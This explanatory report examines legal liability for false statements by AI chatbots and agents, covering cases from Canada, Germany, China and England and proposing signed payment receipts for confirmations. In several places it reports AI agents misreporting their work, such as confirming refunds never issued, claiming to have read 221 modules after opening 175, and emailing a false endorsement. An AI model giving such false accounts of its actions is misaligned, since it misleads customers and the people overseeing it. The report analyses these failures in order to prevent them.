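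A false report of a refund is different because the company still owes the money. The customer may lose only time, which is hard to turn into damages. CTV News' *Air Canada ordered to issue refund to B.C. woman* describes how an airline representative wrote "Your refund is confirmed!" to a passenger, Brenda Peterson, but the $550 never arrived. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay the refund plus $23.58 in interest. It rejected her further claim for $4,000 because she had not proved that the delay caused lost income or other harm. A customer who missed the deadline to dispute a card payment because of such a message could lose the whole sum, but would have to show that they would otherwise have disputed the payment and won.

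Customers may not need to prove carelessness if the company made them a promise. In *RA v. WestJet Airlines Ltd* (2024), a flight from Hawaii to Vancouver was diverted to Victoria. WestJet emailed the passengers an offer to refund their flights, and an employee promised to cover their hotel, food and travel. The airline later argued that it owed only $16.17 of the $1,395.18 fare, because the passengers had flown 98.84% of the distance. The tribunal enforced both promises as changes to the contract, without asking whether anyone had been careless. "Your refund has gone through" reports a payment rather than promising one, but it may imply that the company agreed to pay.

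Customers also have to look after their own interests once something has gone wrong. In *Knight*, the airline sent a refund to a credit card the customer no longer used. The tribunal dismissed his claim because he could have traced the money with reasonable diligence. A customer told that a refund will take five to seven business days can reasonably wait that long, but one who doesn't check for a year may struggle to recover losses from the later months.

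Customers also need proof of what the agent told them. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A customer who closes the chat without one may have to rely on the company's copy of the conversation.

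## Courts in Hamm and Hangzhou on whether a chatbot speaks for its company

Air Canada barely argued that its chatbot's words were not its own, but a cosmetic medicine company in Germany made that argument in full. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected it on 12 May 2026. A few months earlier, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China had decided that a chatbot's promise to pay a user did not bind the company that ran it. Both cases depended partly on *attribution*, the legal question of whether an agent's statement counts as its deployer's own. Both chatbots gave false assurances, but neither falsely claimed to have done something.

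### Dr Rick and Dr Nick

The German company, Aesthetify, sells treatments such as Botox injections. Its two managing directors, known publicly as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, are doctors, but neither is a *Facharzt*, a specialist who has completed recognised further training and passed an exam.

The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which brought the case, has published the judgment. On 3 April 2025, someone asked the chatbot on Aesthetify's website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes and offered to book an appointment. In reply to two more questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist.

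The association sent a warning a week later. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off, had it reprogrammed, and admitted that the answers were wrong, calling them a "regrettable technical oversight". But it refused to pay the association's costs of 260 euros or to sign an undertaking, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the answers, so the association sued.

Aesthetify said that an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's web pages and FAQs, which never described the directors as specialists. The website advertised the specialist titles of some other current and former doctors at the company. The chatbot may have applied those titles to the directors, but the court did not need to establish the cause.

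### Why the answers counted as the company's own

German unfair competition law prohibits misleading "commercial acts", meaning conduct that benefits a business and is directly connected with selling its goods or services. Aesthetify argued that the answers were not its conduct, because the chatbot generated them from statistical probabilities and no person had decided on them. The court rejected this in three steps:

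1. A company can act through software. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treated the documents from an online contract generator as the act of the company behind it, although no employee worked on the individual documents.
2. A chatbot is similar enough. The contract generator combined passages that people had written, which a chatbot may not do. But both programs handle each request without human help, and in both cases the company chose to use the program.
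3. Aesthetify had enough influence over its chatbot. After the complaint, it added an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the word "Facharzt", and a filter to keep the word out of replies.

The German law firm Härting, in *A chatbot gone astray*, summarises the test as responsibility for the tool plus sufficient influence over it. Almost any company can change its chatbot's instructions or switch it off, and so would meet this test. And the filter shows only that Aesthetify could correct an error it knew about.

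Aesthetify cited cases in which a website operator is liable for other people's conduct only if it has failed in a duty to check. The court replied that those rules apply to third parties, such as sellers on an online marketplace, and that a chatbot is not a third party. It added that Aesthetify would have lost under those rules too. People considering a cosmetic procedure obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, so the company should have foreseen the question, and it could easily have prevented the false answer.

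Finally, Aesthetify argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles. The court answered that many consumers place particular trust in a computer's answer because they see machines as less prone to error than people. It reasoned that Aesthetify would not have installed a chatbot otherwise. That inference is weak, since a company may install one because it costs less than an employee. The court cited no research, although the experiments on automation bias give its conclusion some support.

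The court ordered Aesthetify to stop using the three titles for its directors and to pay the 260 euros. Each culpable breach of the order can bring a fine of up to 250,000 euros or detention for the directors. Reprogramming the chatbot did not prevent the order, because German law presumes that someone who has broken the rule once will do so again. Normally, only a signed undertaking removes that presumption.

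The judgment was not final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the case depends on new questions about attribution. *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the case as already on appeal, but permission to appeal doesn't mean that Aesthetify has appealed. It also says the court held the two doctors responsible, but the order is against their company.

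### A campus that did not exist

The Hangzhou case began when a user asked a general-purpose AI app about university admissions. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the app invented a campus of a real Chinese university and insisted that it existed. When the user showed it evidence that the campus did not exist, the app said it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if its information was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

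The court dismissed the claim, probably in December 2025, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an article by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, gives that date and cites a notice of 29 December in which the court announced that the judgment had taken effect. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, dates the dismissal to January 2026, after that notice. The court had not released the judgment when the CTILS article appeared, so the court's reasoning is known only from secondhand accounts.

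On intent, the court held that the app could not make a binding promise itself, because AI is not a legal person in Chinese law. The promise was not the provider's either, because the provider had not authorised the app to make commitments for it and nothing showed that it had used the app to announce a decision to pay. The result would presumably have been different if the provider had programmed the app to offer 100 yuan for every error a user found. The court also thought the user could not reasonably rely on the promise, given how uncertain AI-generated text is.

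The user had to show that the provider had been careless. Chinese law holds producers liable for defective products even if they took care, but the court classified the app as a service. It reasoned that generated text has no stable quality that anyone could inspect, that developers have limited control over individual answers, and that strict liability could hold back innovation.

The provider had to control illegal content strictly, warn users about the app's limits, and use the accuracy measures that were standard in the industry. It did not have to guarantee that every answer was true. The court accepted that the provider had done enough because it had completed the required security filings, used several layers of safeguards, and put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement, and in prominent places on the screen. For professional questions that affect someone's safety or property,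 the court expected more specific warnings at the right moment.

The user also failed to prove harm, since the invented campus had not affected his later decisions. That alone would normally defeat a claim for damages, so the case is a weak test of how careful a provider has to be. Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons note that it leaves open what a provider owes users who suffer real harm, especially vulnerable ones.

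### Why the rulings need not conflict

Most of the difference between the two results comes from what each claimant wanted.

| | Hamm | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | A consumer association | A user of the app |
| Main demand | An order to stop a misleading practice | 9,999 yuan in damages |
| Chatbot | A clinic's own, asked about its doctors | A general assistant, asked about a university |
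| Proof of loss | Not required | Required |
| Proof of carelessness | Not required | Required |

An injunction protects future customers, so the association didn't have to find a patient who had booked a treatment because of the false titles. Under the same German statute, a patient who wanted money back could get damages only if the company had broken the rules intentionally or carelessly and thereby caused the patient's decision. The patient would have had to prove much the same things as the user in Hangzhou, although the Hamm court's remarks on foreseeability would have helped the patient's case.

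A company can also be responsible for what its chatbot says without being bound by it. Aesthetify was responsible for a false description of its directors, but no one asked the court to treat that description as a promise. The user in Hangzhou, however, needed the chatbot's promise to be binding.

The kind of chatbot matters too. Aesthetify knew its directors' qualifications and could have tested the obvious questions about them in an afternoon, whereas the provider of a general assistant can't anticipate every question about every university. The Hangzhou court said it would demand more of services in fields such as healthcare, and Liang expects courts to demand more of companies that have more control and gain more commercially. The Hangzhou court might well have found Aesthetify careless.

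But German courts have also held the operators of general systems responsible for false statements. In LG München I (2026), the judgment of 28 May on Google's AI search summaries, the court treated them as Google's own statements. The summaries had their own wording and structure, and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google alone could influence the system, and it could have compared the summaries with their sources. According to OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), a Hamburg court held the operator of the Grok chatbot liable for falsely claiming that an association received government funding. Outsiders brought both cases, and the Munich order was an interim injunction that required no proof of fault. The remedy therefore seems to explain more of the difference than the type of chatbot does.

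The courts disagree about how much ordinary people trust AI output. The Hamm judges thought that many consumers especially trust a computer's answer, while the Hangzhou court thought that people generally understand AI output to be uncertain. The Munich court took the same view as the Hamm judges, and added that a summary would be much less useful if readers had to check every link behind it.

The facts partly explain the difference between the rulings, since a doctor's specialist title is plausible and an app's offer of 100,000 yuan is not. But if an agent writes "your refund has gone through" above a small notice that AI can make mistakes, the Hamm court's reasoning fits better, because the company has directed the customer to the agent for questions about refunds and the customer has no better source at hand.

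### Apparent authority

A company can be bound by a human agent who acted without its permission. Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, a principal (the person or company an agent represents) must honour what the agent agrees to if the principal's own words or conduct led someone to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. Suppose a shop puts an employee behind a desk marked "Refunds" and privately tells them to approve no more than $20. If the employee approves a $50 refund, the customer can hold the shop to it. The customer's belief has to come from something the shop did, so an employee can't create authority merely by claiming to have it.

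An AI agent on a company's support page fits this pattern fairly well. Aesthetify's chatbot could book appointments, so a patient had good reason to think a booking would bind the clinic, but would have had no reason to think the chatbot could promise free treatment for life. In Hangzhou, nothing the provider did suggested that its app could award compensation.

Sixth Tone mentions a harder example, in which an AI offered a security guard 100,000 yuan to sign his poetry with its company and proposed a signing date. The offer concerned the company's own business, which might make it more believable. But the guard would still need to point to something the company had done to suggest that its chatbot could sign poets.

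The main legal obstacle is that an agent, in law, is normally a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Courts can reach a similar result without doing so. If the AI is only a tool, as the Hamm court held, then the company itself sent the message, and a court can ask what a reasonable customer would take it to mean. Under either approach, the company would be bound by the $50 refund but not by the lifetime of free treatment.

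Apparent authority could also matter when an AI agent falsely reports an action. If a hotel's own AI agent writes "your room is booked", a court might treat the message as the hotel's acceptance of the traveller's request. There would then be a contract even though the booking system has no record of it, and if the hotel was full, it would owe the traveller compensation. If the message came from a travel company's AI agent, the traveller would also have to show that the hotel had let that company accept bookings on its behalf.

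### Rules in the UK, California and the EU

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published on 9 March 2026, that businesses are responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

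The guidance explains existing law and creates no new duties. It warns businesses that agents can mislead customers "both through what they do and do not say", so a closing message that leaves out a failed step could be a breach. It also advises them to label an agent as AI if knowing this might affect customers' decisions, a label that Cursor's "Sam" lacked.

The CMA is less helpful on false reports of actions. In its refund example, it recommends that an experienced person regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers to check that it applies the right time limits and amounts. This would catch an agent that wrongly refuses refunds. But a reviewer without the payment records could easily miss an agent that approves a refund and never issues it, because the conversation would look perfect.

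California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants sued over harm from an AI system they "developed, modified, or used" from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to DLA Piper. Aesthetify's main argument would therefore have been little use in a Californian damages case. But a defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame the customer in part, perhaps for ignoring a link to the correct policy. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, so a claim like the one in Hangzhou could fail in California too.

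The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Unlike the Hangzhou court, it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, however. It compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, with exclusions for professional use. A traveller who pays for a more expensive room has no claim under it, and neither does a customer whose refund never arrives. Someone who loses family photographs after an agent falsely reports a completed backup might have a claim, but would need to show that a defect in the software caused the loss. The claim would usually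 be against the manufacturer, which may not be the business that deployed the agent.

National laws on contracts, negligence and unfair trading therefore still decide most claims over false confirmations.

### Fault-based liability or stricter attribution

A court can automatically treat a chatbot's statement as the company's own and still require carelessness before it awards damages, as the tribunal did in *Moffatt*. DLA Piper suggests that *Moffatt* and the Hamm ruling may show courts in effect making companies strictly liable for chatbots on their own websites. That fairly describes the Hamm injunction, but *Moffatt* rests on a finding of carelessness, though a thin one.

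The case for keeping a fault rule is strongest for general assistants. Their providers can't check every answer in every field, and some would restrict or withdraw a useful service if they had to pay for each error. A fault rule also rewards companies that test their systems and warn their users. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University quoted by Sixth Tone, wants platforms to give clear warnings and keep improving accuracy, and wants courts to consider how much the content could affect users' rights.

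A fault rule depends on the standard of care, though, and the Hangzhou court looked to normal industry practice, which may be poor. If a company's agent had no instructions for handling a failed tool, as in the frameworks that Sethi and colleagues audited, the company could argue that it had been as careful as everyone else.

One argument for stricter attribution compares AI with employees. Schneier on Security says that a company would be liable for inaccuracies in summaries by human writers, so it should not escape liability by using AI to write them. Stricter attribution is also more practical, because a customer who has lost $50 would otherwise have to spend far more than that to prove carelessness. The customer may have a screenshot, but the company has the logs, the instructions and the test results.

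Suppose a company sends 100,000 confirmations of $50 refunds and cuts the false ones from 1,000 to 50 by checking each against its database. Under a fault rule, the 50 customers who received false confirmations might recover nothing for the false message because the company took reasonable care, though they could still claim any refund they were owed. If the company had to compensate every loss, it would pay $2,500, or 2.5 cents per confirmation. It could easily afford that, and it would have a reason to look for the cause of the remaining 50 errors.

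Strict liability for every generated sentence would invite abuse, since people could coax a chatbot into a generous promise and then sue on it. The Hamm court avoided this problem by leaving open what happens when a user provokes a false answer with leading questions. Requiring the customer's belief to be reasonable would exclude most such claims. It would still protect a customer who asks a shop's agent whether a refund has gone through, because the question is ordinary and the shop has the payment record.

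## Liability to people who never dealt with the agent

Jake Moffatt and the user in Hangzhou had each asked the chatbot a question themselves. Someone who never contacted the agent can also lose money because of its false statement, for example after reading about its answer online. In *Chatbots duty of care*, the barrister Wong found only one decision directly about a chatbot's careless statement, *Moffatt*. For claims by people who never contacted the agent, the best guide is a line of much older cases about weighers, auditors and banks.

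### A weigher, an auditor and a bank

In 1918, a seller in New York hired public weighers to weigh 905 bags of beans and send the buyers a copy of the result. The buyers paid by the certified weight. When they tried to resell the beans, they found that the shipment was 11,854 pounds lighter than certified and that they had overpaid by $1,261.26.

The buyers had no contract with the weighers, but New York's highest court let them recover the money. In *Glanzer v. Shepard*, Cardozo (1922) reasoned that the buyers' use of the certificate was the "end and aim of the transaction". The weighers knew the buyers would pay according to the certified weight and had sent them a copy of the certificate for that purpose. He added that a casual answer given out of friendliness or courtesy might not create the same duty.

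Nine years later, the same judge set a limit on this liability. The auditors of a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., certified a balance sheet showing a net worth of more than a million dollars when the company was insolvent. They supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing that Stern would show them to banks and other creditors but not knowing which creditors. Ultramares, a finance company, received a copy, lent Stern money and lost much of it when Stern collapsed. A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576.32 for the auditors' negligence.

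The court overturned the award. Cardozo (1931), in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, accepted that the jury could find the audit careless. But he reasoned that if auditors owed a duty of care to everyone who might see their work, one slip could make them liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Unlike the weighers' certificate, which was mainly for the buyers, the auditors' certificate was mainly for Stern.

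In the English case *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964), the advertising agency Hedley Byrne wanted to know whether its client Easipower could pay for the advertising it had ordered. Hedley Byrne's bank asked Easipower's bank, Heller, which replied that Easipower was good for its ordinary business. Easipower then went into liquidation, and Hedley Byrne lost £17,000, according to the case summary *Hedley Byrne Heller*.

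The House of Lords held that a bank could owe a duty of care to a business in Hedley Byrne's position. Heller did not know Hedley Byrne's name, but it must have realised that the other bank was asking on behalf of a client. Heller still won because it had given the reference "without responsibility on the part of this bank". Hedley Byrne's bank had asked for it on the same terms.

### A known group and a known kind of transaction

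Many American states follow a rule from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs. *Economic Harm*, a chapter of a law casebook, reproduces the rule. It covers a person who, in the course of business or with money at stake, carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their business transactions. Someone who justifiably relies on the information can recover a financial loss if two further conditions hold:

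- They belong to a limited group that the supplier means to guide, or that the supplier knows the recipient means to guide.
- They lost the money in a transaction that the supplier meant to influence, or knew the recipient meant to influence, or in one substantially like it.

The supplier doesn't need to know anyone's name. The casebook illustrates this with a company that asks an accountant for an audit:

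| What the company tells the accountant | What happens | Does the accountant owe the lender or investor a duty? |
|---|---|---|
| The audit is for a $50,000 loan from Bank B | Bank A makes the loan instead | No |
| The audit is for a $50,000 loan from some bank | Any bank makes the loan | Yes |
| The audit is for a $50,000 loan from Bank B | Bank B buys a $250,000 stake in the company | No |

In *Nycal v. KPMG* (1998), the highest court in Massachusetts used this rule to reject an investor's claim against the auditors of a company. The investor had bought about 35% of the company for $34 million in cash and stock. The auditors published their report before the investor began its talks with the company, and they learned of the purchase only a few days before it closed. But the court warned that accountants can't escape liability by deliberately ignoring what they would otherwise have known.

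Other states set different limits. New York also requires some conduct by the supplier linking it to the person who relied. In one case, a lender phoned an auditor before the audit report was finished, and the auditor said at most that nothing wrong had turned up. The court refused to base a duty on the call, because every lender would then make one and get free insurance for its loans. AI agents would make this problem worse, because software could automatically add "we are relying on your answer" to every message.

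New Jersey's courts allowed suits by anyone whose reliance was reasonably foreseeable until the legislature narrowed the rule in 1995. California had also tried a broad duty, but Lucas (1992) rejected it in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* in favour of the Restatement rule.

### Why financial loss gets less protection than injury

Suppose an agent falsely reports that it has cut the power to a factory machine, and a technician who never saw the message gets a severe shock while repairing it. The technician would probably only have to show that the injury was a foreseeable result of carelessness. If the factory then closes for the day, a café next door that loses its lunch trade would probably recover nothing, even if that loss was foreseeable.

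One reason is that physical harm is usually limited to people near its source, while any number of people can read and act on a statement. In *Ultramares*, Cardozo contrasted setting a physical force in motion with "the explosive power resident in words". A firm that charges one fee for an audit could be liable for losses on every loan and investment that anyone makes after seeing it, and the firm has little control over who sees it.

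People who rely on a statement can also often protect themselves. A lender can order its own investigation, ask for security or charge more interest. The English judge Lord Bridge, quoted by Sumption (2018) in *Banca Nazionale del Lavoro SPA v Playboy Club London Limited and others*, added that a duty to everyone would let strangers use expertise that someone else had paid for.

These reasons apply unevenly to AI agents. The fear of unlimited claims makes sense for an answer that spreads across the internet, but much less for a message to one customer about one order. The argument that outsiders can protect themselves is also weaker when only the company can know the truth, since an outsider can't hire someone to check its private shipping records.

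### "Your order has shipped"

No reported decision applies these rules to any of the next three situations, so the conclusions about them are inferences from the older cases.

A café has ordered a $6,000 oven. Its purchasing agent asks the supplier's sales agent whether the oven has shipped, and the sales agent says it has. The purchasing agent then cancels a reserve order with another shop. But the oven is still in the warehouse, and the café pays $600 more for a replacement.

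If the oven is late, the café's simplest claim against the supplier is for breach of contract, which usually requires no proof of carelessness. If the contract doesn't cover the $600, the café could claim negligent misrepresentation and would have to prove the same five elements as Moffatt. It should be able to establish a duty of care easily, because the supplier knows the customer, the order and the likely reason for the question.

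A New York case that Cardozo discussed in *Ultramares* closely resembles a false confirmation from an AI agent. An importer asked a railway company where it was storing some goods, so that it could insure them. The company named the wrong warehouse, the insurance did not apply, and the court held the company liable. The company had the goods, so it was in the best position to know where they were.

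The café's claim is weakest on reliance. The supplier would argue that it was unreasonable to cancel the reserve order without looking up a tracking number, which the café's agent could have done in under a second. The supplier might also argue that nobody relied on the message, since no person read it. That argument should fail because the café chose to let its software make the decision, just as the supplier chose to let its software answer.

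The café could have a bigger problem if its agent did not say whom it was acting for. In the Playboy case, a London casino wanted a reference for a gambler. It had an associated company, Burlington, ask the gambler's bank in order to keep the purpose private. The bank vouched for him up to £1.6 million, although it did not yet hold an account for him. He passed two bad cheques, and the casino lost £802,940.

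The UK Supreme Court held that the bank owed a duty only to Burlington, which had lost nothing. Lord Sumption explained that the bank had no reason to think Burlington was asking on anyone else's behalf. Lord Mance agreed but said the casino should have won if Burlington had asked on behalf of an unnamed client. So if the café buys through a purchasing service, the service's agent should at least make clear that it is buying for a customer.

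*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that computer scientists tend to consider only an agent and its user, while agency law also protects the outsider who deals with the agent. According to the paper, an outsider's rights depend largely on what they know about the agent's relationship with the person it represents. In the Playboy case, the bank was the outsider, and its ignorance protected it.

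People further down the chain have weaker claims. If the café tells an electrician that the oven will arrive on Tuesday, and the electrician turns down other work for that day, the supplier probably owes the electrician nothing. The electrician would have a stronger claim if the café's agent had asked for a date so that an electrician could plan around it.

### An endorsement that another charity never gave

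Suppose a charity spends $20,000 introducing the benefits tool from the AI Village experiment because an agent's email claimed that Heifer had adopted it. There is no evidence that any charity did this.

The charity could sue the organisation running the agent, even though it never dealt with Heifer and did not ask for the email. Those facts matter less because the email was addressed to the charity and meant to persuade it to use the tool. The charity therefore belongs to the known group and made the intended kind of decision. If it had forwarded the email to a second charity, the second charity's claim would be much harder to make.

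The Restatement rule covers information supplied in the course of business or in a transaction in which the supplier has money at stake. A non-profit that promotes a free tool as part of an experiment might fall outside it. The charity would also have to show that the email counted as the organisation's own statement. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives a reason to treat it as one: if people could use agents, keep the benefits and refuse to pay for the harm, nobody else could trust an agent.

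The best recent guide to judging carelessness in England is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement that Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal expert group. It came out in July 2026 and doesn't bind courts. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the Taskforce thinks courts should look for careless decisions in how people designed, tested and deployed the system, instead of judging the false sentence by itself. The charity could point out that the organisers let agents email strangers with nobody reviewing the messages.

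Reliance is the weakest part of the charity's case. It was about to spend $20,000 on the strength of an unsolicited email from an AI agent, and one message to Heifer would have shown that the claim was false. The charity would also have to prove that Heifer's supposed adoption of the tool persuaded it, and that the tool was worth less than it cost to introduce.

Heifer couldn't bring this kind of claim, because it never believed the statement. It would have to rely on some other law, such as one against false endorsements.

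### A policy that a subscriber read about online

A subscriber reads a Reddit post saying that Cursor allows only one device per subscription, cancels, and pays $100 more for a year of a rival product. The subscriber could sue Cursor, but would have to prove that Cursor owed a duty of care to people who read the post.

This claim would very probably fail. Cursor's agent wrote to one customer about that customer's logouts. Under the official comments on the Restatement rule, knowing that your words could be repeated to anyone isn't enough to make you liable. New York's highest court had already rejected a similar claim by a broker's customer who relied on an error in a ticker service, a telegraphic feed of market news. Cardozo noted that if the customer had won, newspapers might have been held liable for their errors too.

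The subscriber's one decent argument is that a rule about subscriptions affects every subscriber, and that subscribers are a limited group whose names the company knows. This argument might have succeeded if the agent had sent the rule to all of them or published it on the company's help page, but a reply to one person's email is hard to describe as guidance for the rest. If the subscriber bought the software for personal rather than professional use, a court might also hold that the purchase was not a business transaction under the Restatement rule.

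Suing the customer who wrote the post would be no easier. That customer quoted the company's email accurately and had no reason to doubt it, so they weren't careless. The post also resembles the casual, friendly answer that Cardozo contrasted with a certificate.

The statement that reaches the most people may therefore create the least liability. A company that misleads one customer directly may have to compensate that customer, but it may owe nothing to thousands of others who read the same email and cancel their subscriptions because of it. The lost subscriptions still give the company a commercial reason to correct the mistake, but the readers bear their own losses.

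### When a company claims to have checked

Outsiders have a better chance if they can prove fraud. Ultramares lost its negligence claim, but the court ordered a new trial on whether the auditors had committed fraud by certifying something they had never checked.

A Stern employee had added $706,843.07 of invented sales to the ledger by hand, and the auditors included the figure without verifying it. They later said they had sampled about 200 invoices, but they did not claim that the sample contained any of the 17 behind the fake entry. They had nevertheless certified as a fact that the balance sheet matched the company's books. "Fraud includes the pretense of knowledge when knowledge there is none," Cardozo wrote, and a sincere belief that the books matched would be no defence. In California, too, Lucas held that auditors can be liable for intentional fraud to any reasonably foreseeable reader.

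A coding agent that wrote "I read all 221 modules" after opening 175 claimed knowledge it did not have. But in law an AI has no beliefs or intentions, so a claimant would have to prove that a person was dishonest or reckless. Slaughter and May report the Taskforce's view that people could be liable for an AI's false statement if they were reckless about whether it was true and meant others to act on it.

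A manager who forwards the agent's report in good faith probably isn't reckless. A company that tells customers its agent "verifies every refund", knowing that the agent has no access to the payment records, would be in much more trouble, because people at the company have made a false claim themselves. It is not settled whether a company commits fraud if it knows its agent often invents checks and continues to use it without correcting them.

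### "AI can make mistakes"

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that AI can make mistakes. A company might expect such a notice to protect it from liability, since the claim in *Hedley Byrne* failed because of a disclaimer.

There is a reasonable case for allowing disclaimers, since people who give information for free should be able to say how far they stand behind it, and anyone who dislikes the terms can look elsewhere. Lord Bridge later summarised the English rule as imposing a duty "subject always to the effect of any disclaimer of responsibility". The Taskforce thinks that someone who merely passes on text labelled as AI output, without knowing or believing anything about it, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* therefore recommends such warnings, as does McMillan.

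But the notice differs from Heller's disclaimer. Heller refused responsibility for one particular reference, and the bank that asked for it had already agreed to this. "AI can make mistakes" is a general warning that leaves open who will pay for them. It also doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check, because if one refund confirmation in a hundred is false, the same notice appears beside all hundred.

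Wong compares a chatbot with a person who gives detailed legal or medical advice for a fee, and argues that it would be odd if a general disclaimer removed that person's duty entirely. English law has also become stricter about disclaimers since *Hedley Byrne*. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), the House of Lords held that a surveyor could not rely on an unreasonable disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house.

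The notice should carry little weight when a company's agent reports on the company's own records, which the company can easily check. It should carry more weight when a general assistant answers a question about somebody else's business, as in the Hangzhou case. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) similarly suggests a higher standard of care for agents built for a specific field than for general agents working in it.

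According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce's final statement confirms that judges can reduce damages when the claimant was partly to blame. If a court found the café one-third responsible for ignoring the tracking number, the café would recover $400 of its $600. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that courts are less likely to blame a private user than a business.

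A notice may also never reach the person who relies on the statement. Someone who quotes a chatbot's answer on Reddit will probably leave out the notice, and a program that reads "status: shipped" may never receive one. A company can hardly argue that people accepted a warning they never saw. But it is also least likely to owe these people a duty, unless it knew that the answer was meant for them.

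## Confirmations that carry evidence

A customer needs evidence from the payment system to know whether a particular refund went through. A general notice that AI can make mistakes isn't enough. Computer scientists reached a similar conclusion about networks more than forty years ago.

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes how the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, sent back an acknowledgement whenever it delivered a message. This was of little use to the program that sent the message, because the receiving computer could crash before acting on it. A useful acknowledgement reports whether the requested work was done, and only the program that does the work can send it.

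This point is an instance of the *end-to-end argument*, the principle that some functions can work completely only with the help of the programs at the two ends of a connection, however reliable everything in between is. Saltzer and colleagues give an example from MIT, where a network checked data for errors each time it travelled from one gateway (a computer that links networks) to the next. Programmers assumed that this made their transfers reliable, but nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, which damaged the source files of an operating system. Their owners had to find the errors by comparing the files with old listings. A file transfer program can catch such errors by reading the finished copy back from the destination's disk and comparing it with the original.

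An AI agent is another intermediate component. If its tool replies "ok" to a refund request, that may mean only that the request arrived.

### Five statuses

Suppose a passenger asks an airline's agent for a refund of $686, the amount in Advani's example of a false success. A confirmation should separate five situations that "your refund has been processed" runs together:

| Status | What has happened | What the agent can truthfully write |
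|---|---|---|
| Requested | The airline's application has sent the request | "I've asked for your refund." |
| Accepted | The payment system has the request but hasn't carried it out | "Your refund is waiting in the queue." |
| Completed | The payment system has issued the refund | "The payment system issued your refund at 14:02." |
| Checked | A separate lookup has found the refund in the payment records | "I looked at 14:05, and the refund is in the records." |
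| Unknown | No reply came, or the replies conflict | "I can't tell yet whether your refund went through." |

If the payment system refuses the request, the agent should report the failure.

A customer may take an "accepted" refund to be a paid one. Saltzer and colleagues discuss computers that take responsibility for a job as soon as they accept the message. They note that the sender still needs a later answer if the job can fail or the program can refuse it, and both can happen with a refund.

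"Completed" can also mislead unless the message names the system that completed the action. For example, an airline's payment system may issue a refund days before the money appears in the passenger's bank account.

Some new designs separate a few of these statuses. In *Epistemic Guard* (2026), the receipt for each tool call has one field for whether the tool ran and another for whether it succeeded. A program that reads both fields won't treat a call that ran and failed as a finished job.

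### A receipt for the $686

The payment system can supply the evidence in the form of a receipt:

1. The airline's application creates a unique request key and stores it with the booking number, the amount and the card the passenger paid with.
2. The application sends the request to the payment system, which issues the refund and enters it in its ledger.
3. The payment system creates a record with a reference number, the amount, the account, the time, the status and the request key.
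4. The payment system signs the record.
5. Ordinary code fills in the agent's message from the record.
6. The passenger's software, or the airline's, checks that the signature is valid, that the record matches the request, that it is recent, and that the refund still stands when it looks up the reference.

The passenger might then read: "The payment system issued a refund of $686.00 to your card ending 4821 at 14:02 on 3 December, reference R-20417." The model can write a friendly sentence around this, but code should insert the amount, the card and the status, because a model that copies them itself can still make mistakes, such as writing $868 instead of $686.

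A *digital signature* uses two linked numbers called keys. The payment system keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a record, its software computes a value from the private key and the contents of the record. Anyone with the public key can check that the value matches the record. If someone changes $686 to $6,860, the check fails. The language model never receives the private key, so it can make up a reference number but not a valid signature.

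The passenger's software also needs to check whose public key it has. Otherwise a fraudster could sign a false record with their own key and send the matching public key with it.

### When no reply comes

If the application sends the request and gets no response, the status is unknown, as with a hotel booking that times out. Sending the request again could pay the passenger twice.

Saltzer and colleagues point out that the network can't prevent this. It handles a repeated request as a new message, so only the program at the end can recognise the duplicate. The request key, which engineers usually call an idempotency key, lets the payment system do that. The application can send the same request again with the same key without refunding the passenger twice. If the payment system already has a refund under that key, it returns the original receipt and moves no money. If it doesn't, it issues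 the refund and returns a receipt.

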